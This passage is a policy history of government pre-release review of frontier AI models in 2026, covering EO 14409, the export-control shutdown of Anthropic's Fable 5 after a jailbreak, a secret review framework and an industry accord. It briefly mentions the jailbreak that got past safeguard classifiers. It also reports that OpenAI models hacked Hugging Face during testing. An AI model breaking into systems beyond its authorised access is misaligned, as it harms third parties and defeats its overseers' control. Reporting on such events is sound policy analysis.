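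A company still chooses most of its own thresholds under the American laws, but California can now fine it for ignoring them. The European code is formally voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, complaining of legal uncertainty. A company that does not sign must comply with the Act by other means.

None of these laws makes a company wait for a government test before releasing a model. California requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require developers to use them. The European code generally expects an independent outside evaluation, but a government need not conduct it. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it, but the company does not need the Commission's clearance before release. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that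 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the Act close to California's.

Testing before release still depended on agreements between governments and developers in Britain and at the federal level in the United States. The Commerce Department signed further agreements with developers in May 2026, and even the June executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported.

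One explanation for the difference is that publishing a framework was already common. California's legislature said in SB 53's findings that major developers had made it an industry practice, but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. Anthropic, which had published its first framework in 2023, supported the bill. Such a law would require little new work from a company that already published a framework, and it would hold less careful competitors to the same standard.

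Anyone can also check whether a company has published a framework, much as a city council could read the gene-splicing guidelines and adopt them. Legislators could start from the list of contents in the Seoul text, but government testing had no comparable public text. The American agreements left much for the company and the government to decide between themselves. A state legislature that wanted to require tests would also have needed staff with the right skills and, for some tests, access to classified information.

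UK AISI, which tests models itself, says that evaluations can find dangers but are not yet good enough to certify that a model is safe. This is a good argument against a law that would allow a model's release only after it passed a test. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to give testers access, because testers can learn something from a model without being able to certify it.

Politics probably better explains why neither government made access mandatory. The Trump administration came to office opposed to most AI regulation. British ministers wanted investment from the companies that the promised bill would have regulated, and those companies could take their business elsewhere. Both governments could also get access to many of the models they wanted to test by asking, which made a statute seem less urgent.

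## From voluntary testing to waiting for clearance, April to July 2026

In autumn 2024, British and American testers got past the safeguards of a new Claude model, and Anthropic released it anyway. In summer 2026, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public until officials had tested it further and, by the company's account, given it a green light. Congress passed no law on the subject in the meantime. Most of the change happened between April and July 2026, starting when Anthropic decided to withhold a model.

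### A list of approved users

Anthropic's Mythos, released in April, could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company considered it too dangerous for the general public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix flaws in their own software before hackers found them. After consulting US security agencies, Anthropic extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 40 more American software companies.

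Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. Anthropic sent the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. The administration approved these users, but at this stage it was not approving the model itself.

Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials responded by threatening export controls, which let the Commerce Department restrict transfers of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. A person close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a telecoms firm at the government's request, without any such threat. Either way, some officials were already considering export controls as a way to decide who could use a model, and the NSA was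 reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic's next release.

### The May agreements and the cancelled ceremony

Meanwhile, the civilian testing programme was growing. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies could take part. NIST presented the results as helping developers make voluntary improvements and announced no power to delay a release.

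Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken a leading role, largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Under a leaked draft, developers could give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in.

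David Sacks had called President Trump that morning, without telling other officials, to warn that the order would lead to de facto licensing, which would slow American development and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. But days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies in his political coalition had urged him to make testing mandatory.

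Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted much of Sacks's argument. They agreed that a company that took part would release its models later than one that did not, that CAISI might lack the staff to handle a queue of models, and that officials could favour some companies when choosing who got early access. They still thought the order was worth having because, without it, officials would keep getting access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and would have to improvise in an emergency.

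### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The main concession shortened the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark would test how well a model could carry out or assist cyberattacks. Models above a certain threshold would count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA would decide which models crossed it. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

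The 30 days were to run before a company released a model to those partners, not before public release. The order set no limit on how long the partner stage could last and no deadline for the NSA's decision. Tillipman points out that the director did not have to wait for a developer to ask. A company could therefore take part willingly without knowing when its customers would get the model.

Section 3(c) addressed Sacks's objection by providing that nothing in section 3 should be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This was narrower than a ban on licensing because it only stopped agencies from citing section 3 as the source of such a power. Section 5(a) preserved every power they already had under other laws, including export control law. Under section 5(c), nobody could enforce the order against the government in court, so a company could not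 sue for breach of the disclaimer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviewed the order for Congress in July and identified the opposite risk, that a voluntary scheme would miss dangerous models. Developers might decline to take part, the threshold might be too narrow, or the review period might be too short to find problems.

Companies looked unlikely to refuse. OpenAI said within days that it would provide early access, and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic also welcomed the order. But the public soon learned less about the existing tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

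### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, but had much stronger safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests and answers and blocked any that seemed to involve hacking. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and UK AISI helped test these safeguards. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic also said it had received explicit approval.

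Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call with the White House about something else, and officials referred him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

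Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official said colleagues had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were vaguer than officials remember. Sacks also said the company had refused to act, which a person close to Anthropic denied, and the two accounts do not resolve that dispute.

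Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

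Under the government's reading of export law, letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export. The restriction therefore covered foreigners living in America, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed this use.

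The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later reported that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of those flaws, and that every other model it tested, including a small, cheap one, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 100 other cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter. The government published no evidence in reply. Anthropic had the stronger technical argument based on the public evidence, though officials may have had classified reasons for their concern.

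Anthropic had notified the government, let it test the safeguards and, by its own account, obtained approval, but it lost the right to offer the model three days after launch. The AI testing agreements offered no equivalent of the safe harbor a company gets when it clears CFIUS. It was also unclear whose approval counted, because CAISI tested models, the NSA was to designate them, and the commerce secretary ordered the withdrawal after a call to the Treasury.

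### The terms of return

Anthropic technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a limited group of American users. He wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress on the risks and had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to the return of Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

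Lutnick's final letter was not published, but Reuters saw a copy, and Sobhan (2026) summarises the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The second condition gave Anthropic less protection than Alcatel had in 2006, when CFIUS could reopen Alcatel's purchase of Lucent only if the companies materially failed to comply.

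Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's own list of commitments. When a model significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, government testers would get early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the original problem was probably modest. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

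The Atlantic Council objected that this private settlement gave the next company no guidance. Commerce often explains export restrictions in the *Federal Register*, but here a competitor could not learn how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each one by how much ability it gave an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helped with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it was to find. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

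### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its own release during the shutdown. On 24 June Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who, according to Axios, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that there were about 20 partners and that the government approved each one.

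OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials chose. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, they described sending the government a list of customers and getting feedback on it, and pointed out that the voluntary framework did not exist yet.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

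Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. Altman did not say what the company had changed. He approved of government testing if it was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next review to go more smoothly because the company now knew how the process worked, which is an early sign of a company planning around the review.

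### Two readings of the summer

Officials maintained that they had neither wanted nor created a licensing system. A senior official told Politico, in a remark quoted by IAPP, that the letter to Anthropic was "a last resort after begging them for hours". Sacks also said that the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would return to the market soon, according to Fortune (2026). Asked about GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026), "No such permission is required or granted", and said that companies alone decided when to release their models. The official also said that Trump's order barred mandatory licensing, but this claim overstates section 3(c).

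Several facts support this account. The government sent OpenAI no order, lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks, and left other companies' models on the market. But a day after the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Lutnick reportedly wanted GPT-5.6 tested and approved. The White House's July statement was accurate about the law but does not explain why OpenAI waited.

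Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after a launch, without agreed thresholds or a formal testing process. The article accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objected to the method. Suspicions about the government's motive were harder to resolve. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate contract dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the export controls, while the White House denied any connection. Because the government had published no criteria, outsiders could not tell whether it would have treated another company the same way.

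By July, the practice for models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos fit the definition of de facto licensing. OpenAI was legally free to release GPT-5.6 in June but waited for clearance. The evidence comes from only two companies, and Anthropic was under a formal order for part of the time. Neither company accepted the practice as an obligation. OpenAI called it a short-term step, and Anthropic asked for a statute with clear rules.

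Sacks had been right that review could turn into something like a licence, but it happened through the improvised, case-by-case demands that Frazier and Rozenshtein had expected if there were no order. Sacks had expected it to happen through the framework, which agencies had not finished writing.

### Why the companies went along

Anthropic's experience was a warning to other companies. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the shutdown told Axios. When Fable 5 went offline, automated work in progress stopped, and customers hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic was then worth more than $900 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to settle quickly. The law firm HSF Kramer advised businesses in a similar position to consider whether negotiating might get them a faster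 and better result than suing.

Fear only partly explains OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic had let American officials test their models since 2024, and OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before Anthropic shut off its models. The shutdown probably does less to explain why OpenAI allowed the tests than why it accepted a restriction on its customers that it openly disliked.

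Companies also hoped to influence the terms. Tillipman observes that the framework was still unwritten in June and that the developers who took part would help write it. They had some reason to expect influence, since the cut from 90 days to 30 had followed industry complaints. OpenAI described its limited preview as the best path to a wider release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Tillipman adds that agreeing to a voluntary system is the best argument against a compulsory one. The wish to avoid a compulsory system fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which was asking for binding rules.

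The third reason was that the leading developers already sold to the government and wanted to sell more. Earlier in the year, after Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, the administration had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. A court temporarily blocked that order, but other developers had seen that a dispute with the government could threaten their federal sales.

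### From preference to contract requirement

Tillipman argues that the government could make review compulsory for its suppliers without ever creating a licence, and describes three routes.

Congress could take the first by passing a purchasing law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. It does not regulate sales to other buyers, but suppliers had to document that their products met the standard, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents. Many suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible version of a product than two versions. A law requiring agencies to buy only reviewed models could spread the practice of review in the same way.

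The second route is through the executive branch. A president issues an order, the White House budget office turns it into instructions for agencies, and agencies write those instructions into contracts, sometimes before the formal purchasing regulations change. This had already happened with another AI policy. After Trump ordered agencies not to buy what he called "woke AI", the budget office issued principles for unbiased AI. The Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to add a clause on unbiased AI to relevant contracts and warned that it could terminate the contracts of suppliers that did not comply.

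On the third route, an agency buying an AI system asks bidders whether their models have been through government review and counts the answer in its assessment, without any new law, regulation or standard clause. Review might be a minimum condition for every bidder or might only improve a bidder's score. Tillipman thinks the scoring version is often more powerful at first, because it changes companies' behaviour before anyone announces a requirement. An agency can later make review a minimum condition.

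These requirements could also reach developers who never sign a federal contract. A consulting firm that builds a federal system on someone else's model is responsible for that model. If the firm certifies something false about the system, it may be liable under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. The firm will therefore want written promises from the developer, even if the agency does not require them.

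Agencies would have reason to rely on a central review, because few of their purchasing staff could judge a model's hacking abilities and none would want to be responsible for choosing a model that later caused a disaster. In March 2026, CAISI had already agreed to help evaluate models for a platform federal agencies use to try out and adopt AI.

Tillipman was describing in June what could follow, and none of the three routes had yet made pre-release review a condition of federal business. Suppliers can also resist, as defence contractors did over cybersecurity certification. But that standard, like FedRAMP's, was public, whereas the threshold for a covered frontier model was to be classified. CAISI's capacity was another obstacle. Its budget was $15 million a year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million to do the work Trump's AI plan had assigned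 it.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much federal purchasing could change a company's decision, though no company is known to have reasoned this way. A firm with a model ready to sell can wait 14 days for review, or it can release the model at once and accept a probability *p* that the government will shut it down for 19 days. The 14 days are close to the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, and the 19 days match the Fable 5 shutdown.

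Suppose first that only lost days of sales matter. Waiting costs 14 days. Defiance costs 19 days if the shutdown happens and nothing if it does not, so the expected cost is 19*p*. The firm does better to wait when

19*p* > 14, or *p* > 14/19 ≈ 0.74.

The firm would comply only if it thought a shutdown was quite likely. Many companies would take the risk, especially if the government had previously shut down only one developer's models.

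Now suppose that a shutdown would also cost the firm government business worth 60 days of sales. This figure is invented. The expected cost of defiance rises to (19 + 60)*p*, and the firm waits when

79*p* > 14, or *p* > 14/79 ≈ 0.18.

A shutdown risk of roughly one in six would almost be enough to make the firm wait. If the firm expected to lose the government business merely for refusing, it would wait even at *p* = 0, because 60 days of lost sales is worse than 14. Officials could get this result without openly threatening anyone.

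In the model, a firm that waits faces no risk of a shutdown, but Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. If a firm that complies still faces a probability *q* of the same losses, the threshold applies to *p* − *q*. If *q* is 0.10, the firm in the second case would wait only if *p* exceeded about 0.28. Officials who shut down an AI model after reviewing it therefore weaken the incentive to submit the next one.

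The calculation leaves out several other things. Days are not equally valuable, since a company may lose more by launching after a competitor than by missing two quiet weeks later in the year. A shutdown does more harm per day than a delay because it interrupts customers who depend on the model, and some of them will not return. A limited preview reduces the loss from a delay because the company still has some customers, as OpenAI did. The length of a review is uncertain, and officials may ask for changes that make the product less useful. A company might win in court, or it might want the review because government testers could find a dangerous flaw that its staff had missed. The calculation also covers only one launch, while a frontier developer expects to deal with the same officials again within months.

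## Review becomes routine, August to December 2026

While officials hurried to finish the voluntary framework by 1 August, Sam Altman returned to Washington to brief them on OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the review process, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was ready but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House briefed a group of companies the next day but did not plan to publish the framework's text.

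The framework seems mostly to have written down existing practice. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, it was likely to mirror the evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on the draft, but neither they nor Meta had seen the final details before the briefing.

### What the framework contains

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, drawing on press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A developer can hand over such a model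 for up to 30 days before release, and officials want it as close to its final form as possible. That should reduce the problem American testers had with the unfinished version of OpenAI's o1. Officials from several agencies run the review, with no single agency in charge.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps a detailed log of who uses it. Axios reported that employees would also have limited access, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a 30-day review could slow research on the next model as well as delay the launch of the current one, because developers use unreleased models in their own work.

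The companies at the White House meeting, including Nvidia and the main developers, agreed to the arrangement, but only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that built a very capable model would therefore have to ask officials whether the framework applied to it.

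The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it says that none of its terms restrict such models once a developer has released them. Officials can ask a company to delay a launch or limit its customers, but they cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Officials had considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and a public warning.

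Open-weight developers disagreed about whether the exclusion helped them. It spared them a review, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Others thought it could help Chinese companies, since their open models would reach the market without the delays that American closed models faced. No sales figures yet show either effect.

### The fight over publication

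People who disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the regulated companies had read. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the text.

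The White House argued that some national security tests had to stay secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but not for the definition of a covered model or the criteria officials apply. Unless these are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had friends in the administration. The distinction is sensible, and CFIUS already makes it by keeping filings confidential while publishing its procedure.

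Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August. To force disclosure, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments on 1 September. The group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In its complaint, it called the system a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Berg (2026) in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. A White House spokesperson said that just because something was unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

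The two sides reached an agreement in September about producing documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

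The framework is seven pages long and is dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which seems to conflict with the spokesperson's remark, unless the remark was about other material. The government identified only one record on the legal authority, a 24 May draft of the executive order that includes a discussion with Justice Department lawyers, and withheld that too. The agencies may have had no separate legal analysis of the framework, although the search could have missed one.

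The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the "trusted partners" that officials had cleared to use a model before its release. They run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, to 17 September, an average of one message every three days. The government justified keeping them secret by citing the confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. So officials were still choosing a model's early users well after the improvised decisions of June, and the framework had not ended the practice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

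### The releases of September

GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent model reviewed after the administration finished the framework. OpenAI had decided that Astra crossed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, the level at which a model can find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them without human help. In August the company paused some internal work on the model to add stricter safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. The administration then reviewed the model. Altman told Axios that the review was a "productive process", and OpenAI said officials asked for no changes to the safeguards. On 3 September the company released Astra to business users in Daybreak, its programme for approved testers, and announced a version with extra protections for paying ChatGPT users.

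In July, by contrast, OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks about GPT-5.6, according to Altman, as quoted by Smillie. Officials may have reviewed Astra less strictly, or OpenAI may have learned what they wanted and done it in advance. The second explanation would be better evidence of an emerging norm, because people who have learned a rule seldom need correcting. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing what officials tested. Altman also said that the release had taken longer than the company hoped, but OpenAI's own pause could explain that.

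Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. American testers had access before the launch, but UK AISI did not. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

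On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and a companion model, GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro, but a senior US official defended the request, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

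That remark is the clearest official statement that review had become routine. It also went further than the White House had in July, when an official insisted that companies alone decided when to release their models. But the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. UK AISI had helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the British results. Both cases fit the policy only if the Americans went first, and the public record does not show whether they did.

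In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its authority (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The company was applying its own standard, and nothing suggests that a government finding prompted the decision. A company's own safety staff could evidently still be a bigger obstacle to a launch than the federal review.

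Much less is public about the November models, which included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. There is no account of an American review of either model comparable to Altman's remarks on Astra. The British institute reported in December on tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic had not permanently excluded it.

### Britain goes to the back of the queue

The American request interfered with an older informal arrangement, in which UK AISI tested models by agreement with their developers. No statute protected that access, so the companies could suspend it as soon as a government with more power over them asked.

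British testers can still examine a model after its launch, but by then the developer has less chance to fix what they find before customers use it. This matters because the British institute seems to have been more productive than its American counterpart. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none from the American institute. The American testers may have reported theirs privately, particularly if the findings were classified.

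Altman had said in early September that working with safety institutes in the US, Britain and other countries would become more important as models improved, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. If Politico's report is right, within three weeks his company was withholding a model from the British institute, which suggests that a developer's belief in international testing gave way quickly when American officials wanted something else. A spokesperson for the institute said it continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

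### The testing office

CAISI, the federal office with the most experience testing models, had lost influence by then. Transformer ranks its small technical staff among the strongest in Washington, but no company or agency had to act on CAISI's findings. It seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June shutdown, yet its results had little effect on the decision. People closer to the president had more influence, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

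Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a struggle behind this instruction. Some officials thought the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing role. OpenAI and other developers argued that CAISI should keep its powers. The White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

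The office also kept losing its directors. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, then also became acting director of CAISI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Other estimates are nearer $15 million, which would still be far less than UK AISI's budget.

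In autumn 2026 the office was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A more important change was informal. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office, although CAISSI still belonged to the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

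Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a favoured company, or exaggerate one about a company out of favour. Burns's removal makes the second possibility easy to imagine. Others think closeness to the president would help the office, because it might bring more money and more attention to its results. They have a point, since CAISI's formal independence had given it little say over Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. But influence gained this way depends on staying in favour, and the office no longer publishes reports that would let outsiders notice if its conclusions changed. The reporting line would matter less if the office started publishing them again.

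A weak testing office also limits what review can establish, even when review is routine. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that no standard process exists for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

### The Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. The accord followed several frightening incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.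 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledges.

Each signatory promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
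3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

No layer of the Accord gives the government a part in testing. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, observes that the White House had apparently moved in the opposite direction from its June order, which arranged for federal scrutiny before release. The two systems can coexist, though. Federal review looks mainly at what a hostile user could do with a finished model, while the Accord also covers what a model might do by itself during training. Companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

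Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also described the document as "almost like a constitution". Trump was the one asking for the commitments, so his remarks show what he expected more than what the companies felt. The document's text is better evidence of the companies' view. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes their promise to carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required". That comes close to the sense of obligation that lawyers look for in a custom, though a company might also sign such a promise to avoid a statute.

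The Accord adds that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The 2023 pledges were a stopgap, with regulation expected to follow. The new clause presents regulation only as a possibility and gives no date. Still, the signatories have agreed that these steps could suit a law, so it would be somewhat awkward for them to argue later that they were unworkable.

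Under the Accord, the companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Unlike a statute, a voluntary document cannot protect such meetings or put a public body in charge of them.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' promises.

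### What deadlines add

The Force met the six signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said only that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

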